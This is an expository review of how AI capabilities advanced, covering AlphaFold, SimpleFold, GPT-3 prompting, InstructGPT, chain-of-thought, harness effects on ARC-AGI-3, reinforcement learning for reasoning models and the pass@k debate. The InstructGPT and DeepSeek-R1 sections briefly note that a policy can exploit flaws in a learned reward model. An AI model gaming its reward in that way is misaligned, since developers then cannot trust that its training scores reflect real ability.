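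More compute alone would probably not have brought the first AlphaFold to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. If it needed 100 times as many structures as AlphaFold 2 for the same accuracy, matching AlphaFold 2 would have taken over 10 million experimental structures, and laboratories had produced little more than a hundredth of that number. This estimate is rough, since the ratio may differ at higher accuracy.

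Some related tasks remain unsolved. Many proteins switch between shapes, but AlphaFold 2 usually predicts only one. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes a retrained version that correctly predicted 57 per cent of the alternative shapes it had not seen in training, but consistently failed on proteins that refold into a substantially different structure.

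### Complexes with other molecules

Proteins work by attaching to other molecules, but AlphaFold 2 can represent only amino acids. In one 2020 test protein, it arranged the atoms around a zinc ion correctly but could not place the ion. DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 (2024) predicts complexes of proteins with other kinds of molecule. It uses diffusion, which starts from random atom positions and removes the randomness step by step. Boltz-1, Chai-1 and Protenix, released by other groups in 2024 and 2025, reproduce AlphaFold 3's architecture. *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction* reports a similar extension of RoseTTAFold, a rival system, to assemblies that include DNA and RNA.

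Predicting structures that contain DNA is a new-task gain in a stricter sense relative to AlphaFold 2, which could not output a strand of DNA with any amount of compute and so has no performance curve on the task. Older programs could already fit small molecules into known protein structures, so whether the gain over them counts as a new task again depends on the accuracy required. Predicting complexes made only of proteins took less of a change, because DeepMind could retrain the AlphaFold 2 design on examples of them. Data are a tighter constraint for RNA, as Ahdritz and colleagues counted only 1,664 RNA structures in the public archive.

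### SimpleFold and the specialised design

AlphaFold 3 and its reproductions kept the table of pairs and the costly triangle operations. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, tested whether a model could do without them. Their system, built at Apple, consists of general-purpose Transformer blocks. It learns by mixing a real structure x with random noise ε,

x_t = t·x + (1 − t)·ε

and predicting the direction x − ε that leads from noise to structure. To fold a new protein, it starts from pure noise and follows its predictions for 200 to 500 small steps.

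| Model | Parameters (millions) | Trillion operations per pass | Average GDT-TS, CAMEO | Average GDT-TS, CASP 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 95 | 30.9 | 84.4 | 78.3 |
| ESMFold | 710 | 3.4 | 82.6 | 62.2 |
| Smallest SimpleFold | 94 | 0.07 | 74.6 | 51.3 |
| Largest SimpleFold | 2,860 | 1.4 | 80.2 | 63.9 |

The largest SimpleFold comes close to AlphaFold 2 on the easier test but is 14 points behind on the harder one. SimpleFold and ESMFold both replace the table of related sequences with a protein language model, a network trained on large numbers of sequences. The parameter counts exclude this language model. ESMFold keeps the specialised treatment of pairs, yet SimpleFold slightly outscores it on the harder test. The two differ in other ways, but the result suggests that AlphaFold 2's remaining lead comes more from its direct use of related sequences than from its triangle updates.

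SimpleFold also needs hundreds of passes per prediction, which partly offsets its low compute per pass. For a protein of 256 amino acids, Wang and colleagues timed AlphaFold 2 at 8 seconds and the largest SimpleFold model at 16 seconds with 200 steps. SimpleFold was faster only for much longer proteins.

SimpleFold also depended on the specialised models that it might replace. It trained on about 9 million structures, of which only about 160,000 came from experiments. AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold had predicted the rest. Accuracy tended to improve as Wang and colleagues added more of these predictions, which were not available in 2020. AlphaFold 2's built-in geometry therefore looks like a substitute for data, very valuable when experimental structures were the only examples and less so once a specialised model had generated millions more.

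### Are new capabilities most of progress?

Hernandez and Brown argue that first demonstrations of a capability, like AlexNet, are probably a larger part of progress than the reductions in compute that follow. OpenAI describes a pattern in which a new capability first takes a lot of compute and refinements then reduce the amount needed, and compares it to the chip industry's "tick tock" cycle.

Their evidence is much better for the second stage. In Go, they estimate that AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero with one-eighth of the compute about a year later. For the first stage, they only guess that the early game-playing network DQN could have needed 1,000 times more compute, or more, to match AlphaGo. A factor of 1,000 is about ten halvings of compute and a factor of 8 is three, so on these numbers the new capability accounts for most of the progress.

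But DQN might have stopped improving long before it reached AlphaGo's level. In Hernandez and Brown's main example, image classification, new capabilities outweigh efficiency only if AlexNet's gain over earlier methods was larger than the 44-fold saving that followed. That is plausible, but they did not try to measure that gain either. Their argument is a good reason to treat measured savings as incomplete, but it gives little basis for estimating how much is missing.

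AlphaFold 2 only partly fits the two-stage picture. Later versions did need less compute. The 2020 entry averaged over repeated runs of the network, and Jumper and colleagues later found that dropping this step made predictions eight times faster with almost no loss of accuracy. But the first demonstration did not use an especially large amount of compute, and its most expensive input was decades of laboratory work on protein structures.

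The new capability is also hard to separate from the performance gains that led to it. The first AlphaFold had already improved on earlier methods, and AlphaFold 2 combined many changes that each added some accuracy. With a lower accuracy target, the same changes would count as savings in compute or data. Counting the new capability separately would then count part of the progress twice.

Researchers could test the argument by retraining the 2018 system with increasing amounts of compute and data and extrapolating to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The OpenFold experiments come closest, but they trained the newer method on less data instead of scaling up the older one, so they did not measure how much compute the older one would have needed.

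## Prompting, instruction training and tools

AlphaFold 2 got its new ability from a new design and a full training run. Language models have often gained abilities with less compute, through a better prompt, a short period of further training, or software that gives the model tools and a memory. These methods leave the compute-intensive first stage of training unchanged, which raises the question of whether they can create an ability or only make an existing one usable.

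### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

Until 2020, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it on thousands of examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put the task in the prompt instead. Their model, OpenAI's GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. A few-shot prompt contains several solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one for the model to complete. A one-shot prompt contains a single solved example, and a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. In this method, called in-context learning, the model learns from the prompt without any change to its parameters.

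| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| WebQuestions | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% | 45.5% |
| Natural Questions | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% | 44.5% |

On the three question-answering tests, the earlier system had the advantages of fine-tuning and a large collection of documents to search.

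These results are mostly due to scale. GPT-3 had nearly the same architecture as GPT-2, apart from a change to the attention pattern in some layers. Researchers had already tried in-context learning with GPT-2, but it scored only 4 per cent on Natural Questions. GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters and trained on 570 gigabytes of text, up from 40. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, says participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scaling up.

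GPT-3 therefore mainly moved along the existing curve of performance against compute. The algorithmic part is the few-shot prompt, which includes solved examples of the task. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the advantage of few-shot over zero-shot prompts often grew with size. On LAMBADA, adding solved examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised the largest model's by 10.

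### Training a model to follow instructions

A model that has learned to continue web pages does not necessarily do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a French prompt asking for a short story about a time-travelling frog. GPT-3 responded with more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps.

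They first hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each prompt. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. For each pair of answers, where the contractor preferred y_w to y_l, the loss is

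−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, σ gives an 88 per cent chance that a person would choose it.

In the last step, the language model answered new prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted its parameters to increase

r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

Here π is the probability that the current model gives to its answer, and π₀ is the probability that the model from the first step gives to the same answer. The second term penalises drift from that earlier model, which might otherwise lead to strange text that scores well only because of flaws in the reward model. The team also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, because without it the model got worse at several standard language tests.

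Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. GPT-3's original training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is about 8.6×10^19 FLOP). At the same size, fine-tuning on the written answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, or 0.13 per cent of that, and the full InstructGPT model took 60, or 1.6 per cent.

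Those percentages leave out the contractors' work. The small model also learned from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, so its own size understates the computation that went into it, as in distillation. The test also measured what the training optimised, on similar prompts. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, which is somewhat reassuring. However, InstructGPT lagged behind GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation, even when GPT-3's original training text was mixed into its training.

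### Chain-of-thought prompting

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed only the examples in the prompt. Each of their eight examples showed the working between the question and the answer, and the model then wrote out its own working for a new question. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, this more than doubled the scores of the largest versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM (540 billion parameters). On one-step problems, it made little difference or slightly lowered scores.

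The benefit appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and often scored lower than they did with ordinary prompts. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), also led by Jason Wei, reports that the benefit begins at about 10^23 FLOP of training compute.

These figures make the boundary look sharper than it is. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reexamined the same results in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* and found that the 62-billion-parameter PaLM gained more on GSM8K from worked examples than from scaling up to 540 billion parameters. Training the 62-billion-parameter model took about 2.9×10^23 FLOP, which puts it above the compute threshold despite its smaller size. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM, at about 4×10^22 FLOP, is below both thresholds, yet it still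 gained from worked examples on a test of sports knowledge.

Chain-of-thought prompting is a clear example of scaling enablement. With ordinary few-shot prompts, larger models often did little better than smaller ones on reasoning tasks, but with worked examples in the prompt, performance improved more with size. The method uses more computation at inference because the working can be ten times as long as the answer. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length without such examples.

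### Converting the gains into compute

Davidson and colleagues estimated compute-equivalent gains for more than a dozen such additions. They ran no experiments, so they mostly looked for published results in which a small model with the addition beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is then a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, for example, took about 1.5×10^22 FLOP to train and outscored GPT-3, which took 3.1×10^23, so its gain is more than 20.

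| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, share of original | Cost of use, multiple of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | about 9 on several tests | none | up to 10 |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on word problems | 0.05% | 200 |
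| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | over 67 on hard mathematics; about 5 on easier tests | 10% | 1 |
| InstructGPT | over 3,900 on following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.3% | 1 |

Most of the gains were above 5 and some were above 20, while the extra training usually cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The estimate of InstructGPT's cost is lower than OpenAI's because it leaves out the text from the original training data that OpenAI mixed in.

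The figure of 3,900 deserves little weight. It multiplies a gain of 30 from the written answers by a gain of 130 from reinforcement learning, and no GPT-3 model was large enough to check the result. It implies that a model without instruction training would need about 5 trillion parameters to match the 1.3-billion-parameter model that had it. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined gains are well below the product of the separate ones.

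When a baseline improves slowly with compute, a small change in its slope can greatly change the extrapolated gain. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5, and the researchers assumed it had used ten times the training compute. An agent program called LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier one, so they calculated that the improvement was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. Had GPT-4 been only 10 points ahead, the same calculation would give about 8,000. The researchers call the estimate very uncertain, and they have similar doubts about a figure of 1.2 million for one mathematics test.

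A method may even show a large gain because the plain model gets worse with scale. Davidson and colleagues credit InstructGPT with a gain of over 130 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, because the 1.3-billion-parameter version beat the largest GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues report that their model of that size did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of equal size. If both comparisons concern the same version and score, GPT-3 must have got worse as it grew. The gain would then come entirely from that decline, since the training itself slightly lowered the score.

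A gain cannot be converted into an equivalent increase in training compute when the plain model cannot attempt the task. One 2023 system connected GPT-4 to web search and a liquid-handling robot, then planned and carried out chemical syntheses. A model that only produces text could not have carried them out. Davidson and colleagues therefore give no figure for many agent programs and suggest comparing one agent design with another. That would measure progress among agents, but not the gain from enabling a model to act.

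### Created or brought out?

Instruction training seems mostly to bring out abilities that GPT-3 already had. The instruction data were over 96 per cent English and contained little code, yet InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about programs. GPT-3 could do these things too with more careful prompting, and it answered one of the code questions about half the time. The 13,000 training prompts probably taught the model when to use what it had learned from the web, rather than teaching it French or programming.

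It is harder to tell whether few-shot prompts teach a model something new or draw on its earlier training, and Brown and colleagues chose the term "in-context learning" to leave that question open. Fifty translated sentences are too few to learn French from, so a translation prompt must draw on earlier training. But GPT-3 could also use a made-up word after seeing its definition once, and that word's meaning had to come from the prompt.

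Wei and colleagues tested two simple explanations for why chain-of-thought prompting works. If the written reasoning only helped the model recall relevant knowledge, it should also help when it came after the answer, but scores were then about the same as with ordinary prompts. If the benefit came from the extra computation, a row of dots in place of the reasoning should help, but it did not. The model evidently had to write down intermediate results and build on them. Its parameters had not changed, so it could already carry out this procedure, but it did not do so without worked examples in the prompt.

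Tools can give a system abilities that its model does not have on its own. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that learned to use a web browser from about 6,000 human demonstrations, could look up facts that were missing from its training text.

The dispute hardly matters for deciding whether something is a new-task gain, because an ability that nobody could use was unavailable whatever the budget. It matters more for forecasts, because if prompts and light training only bring out existing abilities, the pretrained model limits what they can achieve. It also matters for safety testing, since a model may turn out to be more capable than it seemed at release. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing for dangerous abilities with the best additions available and leaving a margin for ones not yet invented.

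### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted from the performance of small models. In a 2023 reply, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that most of these apparently sudden gains are artefacts of the metric. Tests often give credit only for a completely correct answer, so steady improvement on parts of the answer doesn't show up in the score.

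For example, suppose an answer takes ten steps, mistakes in different steps are independent, and the error rate per step halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute (arbitrary units) | Steps correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 80% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 60% |

Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the ability appeared suddenly between 10 and 1,000 units. On a test with a few hundred questions, the first score would probably come out as zero and the second as barely above zero.

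There is some direct evidence that wrong answers can hide partial success. Wei and colleagues read 50 of the wrong answers that a 137-billion-parameter model gave to word problems and found the working almost correct in 46 per cent of them. *Reasoning with Language Model Prompting* (2022), a survey of the field, also mentions that scoring only the final answer may conceal improvement in the intermediate steps.

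The artefact argument is weaker for methods that harm small models and help large ones. Solved examples in the prompt lowered the smallest GPT-3 model's score on LAMBADA and raised the largest model's score on the same metric. Stretching or compressing the metric's scale cannot change which of two scores is higher. Another metric might rank the prompts differently, but only if it measured something else, such as how close a wrong answer is to the right one.

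The choice of metric also affects how a method is classified more than it affects the compute-equivalent gain. In the example, two models with the same share of steps correct also have the same share of whole answers correct, so the compute needed to match a given model is the same under both metrics. But a method that takes a model from 60 to 90 per cent of steps correct looks like a performance gain when measured by steps and much like a new task when measured by whole answers. Partial credit is the better guide for predicting when an ability will become useful, though the jump in whole answers matters to someone who needs a correct sum or a working program.

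### Tools, memory and ARC-AGI-3

By 2026, developers were surrounding models with much more software, and test results could depend heavily on it. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people needed. A program called a harness passes the state of the game to the model, sends the model's moves back to the game, and determines how much of the history the model can see.

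OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the official harness for the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and it cut off the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens as before.

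In September 2026 the benchmark's organisers ran OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra on a separate set of non-public games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The best score was 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which retains reasoning and uses compaction. The two runs used different amounts of reasoning, so the rows below are a fairer comparison.

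| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same reasoning setting, the gap between the adapter and the Standard harness ranges from 36 to 80 points. Context management mattered more than the reasoning setting. Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The adapter was cheaper at every setting, and used 49 per cent fewer tokens on games that both harnesses solved.

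The gap shows that the same trained model can fail or succeed on these games depending on what it can retain, but it does not show how much of Astra's progress came from context management. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Even with retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored only 38.3 per cent on the public games, so a better model accounted for a large part of the improvement.

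OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness removes something Astra had learned to depend on. The gap therefore doesn't show how much a model that never had a memory would gain from one. Removing batch normalisation from a trained image classifier exaggerates its importance in the same way. A model trained with only written notes might lose much less on the Standard harness. The comparison also changes two things at once, and it gives no compute-equivalent gain without scores for larger or smaller versions of Astra.

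Which harness is better depends on the purpose. The Standard harness runs every company's model the same way, while the adapter is closer to how people use OpenAI's products. ARC Prize now reports results from both. It also tried a third harness that let Astra write and run code, which Astra used to build maze solvers and planning programs for individual games. The organisers treat those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because their human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. They do not claim that any of these runs shows Astra is a general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals that much real work lacks.

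## Reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that have learned by trial and error to work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024. Researchers had already found through chain-of-thought prompting that large models do better when they write out their working. Reasoning models are trained with rewards for working that leads to a correct answer. This training raises scores on tests that earlier models could partly pass, and it lets models improve with more compute, both in training and in use. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets models solve problems they could not solve before.

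### Sampling, checking and reinforcing

InstructGPT learned from a reward model that imitated human preferences. Reasoning models learn mainly from problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a numerical answer or programming tasks with automatic tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used it to turn its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base into DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by repeating three steps:

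1. The model writes 16 attempts at each of 32 problems.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives the attempt a reward, which is higher if the answer is correct.
3. The training adjusts the parameters so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on the attempt's advantage, which compares its reward with those of the other attempts at the same problem:

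advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.9, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

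A cap limits how far one batch can change the probability of any token, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model, as in InstructGPT. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over the whole run. The program also rewarded the model for separating its reasoning from its answer, but no reward depended on how the model reasoned. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these problems because a model can learn to exploit their flaws.

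After 10,400 steps and about 5.3 million attempts, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. Write-ups from early 2025, such as the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), give a lower final score of 71.0 per cent for a single answer. This training took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 per cent of pretraining compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

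The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, as it began to check its work and try other approaches. Attempts in which the model catches its mistakes succeed more often, so the training reinforces them. Accuracy and answer length jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

Developers can therefore use more compute either by training for longer or by giving the finished model more inference compute, also called test-time compute.

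### Why the model must already succeed sometimes

If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Success rate per attempt | Any success in 16 attempts | Any success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 56% | 96% |

If a model had a 0.01 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt, only about one in twenty of DeepSeek's training steps, each with 512 attempts, would contain a correct answer. At 5 per cent, a typical step would contain about 26. Better pretraining could therefore turn this kind of training from almost useless to effective without any change to the training method.

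Problems can also be too easy. A model that solves a problem 95 per cent of the time gets all 16 attempts right in 44 per cent of cases, and then learns nothing from them. Khatri and colleagues dropped problems once the model solved them at least 90 per cent of the time.

DeepSeek's early attempts at this training failed on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. But size is not the only requirement. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists a 7-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, that scored 56.4 per cent on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0 per cent.

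Pretraining data may explain part of the difference. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) argues that a short stage of later training cannot easily add basic skills that pretraining left out. When developers save most examples of explicit reasoning for later stages, models need about 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens before they begin to combine even two facts. The paper recommends mixing such examples into pretraining from early on.

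### How much pretraining the gain is worth

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match the test scores of o1, the reasoning model probably based on it. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the test scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, this ratio, called the compute-equivalent gain, was about 9.

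They repeated this for two mathematics tests, for other OpenAI reasoning models, and for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they assumed was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. The results ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20 per cent more training compute than the models they came from.

Ho and Berg call the estimates highly uncertain because they had few models to fit and had to guess which pairs belonged together. They also fit the curve as if all of the GPT models' improvement came from compute, although later models had better algorithms too. This makes compute look more effective than it is, so the gain from reasoning may be larger than they estimated.

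They suggest that reasoning training may have been a bigger advance than the Transformer, at least on these tests. But the comparison depends on scale, because the Transformer's gain over the LSTM seems to grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the gain was already well above 10 at a typical 2017 compute budget.

The gain also varies by task. About 10 per cent of the tests that Epoch AI tracks showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, including one on identifying where a photograph was taken. Another test showed little improvement in creative writing. Most tests have definite, easily checked answers, like the problems used to train reasoning models, so an average over tests probably overstates the benefit for other work.

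### Better training or longer answers

Reasoning models are much more expensive to use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking, which multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg compared the versions with and without extended thinking and attributed about half of the gain to training and half to the longer answers, so a tenfold gain would be roughly threefold from each. But the half attributed to training includes the effect of the two- to threefold increase in length that came without extended thinking.

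In the same data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rises by a roughly constant number of points each time its output length doubles. Extending this trend down to the length of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers estimates how the newer model would score if its answers were equally short. Any advantage it would still have over the older model comes from training alone, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer output.

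| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5, competition problems | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The last row probably exaggerates the difference, because a straight line ignores the fact that scores cannot fall below zero. A curved line still gives a smaller gain from training than from length. The comparison covers only one pair of models and also assumes that one came from the other.

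Even so, training accounts for some of the gain from longer answers. An older model that wrote 30 times as much might not have improved, because it had not learned to use the extra length. The split between training and length depends on which is added first, as it does for algorithms and compute in image classification. The gain at equal length is a performance gain, and the larger gain from longer answers is scaling enablement.

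Whether reasoning saves compute overall depends on how much people use the model. Suppose reasoning improves a model as much as ten times the pretraining compute would, adds 20 per cent to its training compute and makes its answers 30 times as long. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with ten times the pretraining compute has about 3.2 times the parameters, so each answer takes about 3.2 times as much compute as the original model's. The reasoning model then uses less compute in total than the larger model only if answering the same questions with the original model would take less than about a third of that model's training compute. Reserving long answers for hard questions would raise that threshold.

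### Ceilings and efficiency

Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between o1 and its successor o3. If reinforcement learning starts at 3.75 per cent of pretraining compute, a developer can multiply it by 27 before total training compute doubles. After that, each further increase takes about as much compute as scaling up pretraining did.

To find out what the extra compute buys, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 maths problems, holding back 1,000 for testing. They described the share of correct answers R after training compute C with an S-shaped curve:

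R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. A method can therefore raise the ceiling, approach it with less compute, or do both.

Short tests can favour a method that performs worse with more compute. In an invented example, methods X and Y both start at 0.30. Method X has a ceiling of 0.50, with B = 2 and C_mid = 1,000 GPU-hours. Method Y has a ceiling of 0.61, with B = 1.5 and C_mid = 3,000 GPU-hours.

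| GPU-hours | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 4,000 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 16,000 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

A researcher who stopped before 4,000 GPU-hours would choose X. At 16,000 GPU-hours, Y reaches a score that X cannot reach with any amount of compute, so Y has no finite compute-equivalent gain over X.

Khatri and colleagues first changed one design choice at a time in a standard method, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours.

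| Change | Ceiling | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the output layer | from 0.52 to 0.61 | no clear gain |
| CISPO or GSPO, newer rules for limiting each update, instead of DAPO | much higher | higher for CISPO in a later test |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | higher | lower |
| Larger batches | higher | slower early progress |
| Writing new attempts without waiting for each update to finish | about the same | much higher |

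The tests of answer length and batch size came later and used the improved method. Using more precise arithmetic is a small change with a surprisingly large effect. The chips that generate the attempts and those that update the model run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio of these probabilities, and small errors in that ratio can distort training.

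The researchers combined the best choices into a method called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most reversals now left the ceiling almost unchanged and mainly reduced efficiency. Going back to DAPO, for example, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. Precise arithmetic also made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it helped again in a larger mixture-of-experts model. As with language-model recipes, a component's measured contribution depends on the other components used with it.

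The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including one run of 100,000. A curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half. The ceilings estimated from the 4,000-hour runs are less certain. Three identical runs of ScaleRL suggest an error of about 0.02 in the ceiling, but a short run may not show where the curve will level off.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a straight line with no ceiling, plotted against the logarithm of compute. The two often fitted almost equally well over the first 200 training steps. With nearly twice the compute, a model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Either way, a fitted ceiling applies to one model and one set of problems, not to reinforcement learning in general.

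### The pass@k dispute

The case for a new-task gain depends on whether the training creates solutions or makes existing ones more likely. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. To estimate pass@k for one problem, they can take n attempts, of which c are correct, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k includes a correct one:

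pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k)/(n choose k)

A model's pass@1 can rise while its pass@k falls. Suppose, before training, a model solves half of the problems in 40 per cent of attempts and the other half in 1 per cent. Training raises the first rate to 90 per cent and lowers the second to 0.1 per cent.

| Attempts (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 45% |
| 4 | 45% | 50% |
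| 16 | 57% | 51% |
| 256 | 96% | 61% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. The original model could also solve almost every AIME problem that the trained model solved.

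Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems that the models solved, and found that the original model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing is unlikely to pass a full set of tests. The original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning outperformed its original version at every number of attempts. The researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning helps models find solutions they already have more reliably, but doesn't teach them fundamentally new ones.

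ProRL, also from 2025, is the main evidence on the other side. According to Khatri and colleagues, it trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks, with several measures to keep the model's attempts varied. The trained model reportedly found solution strategies that the original model did not have. Longer training on more varied tasks might therefore produce new strategies where shorter runs did not.

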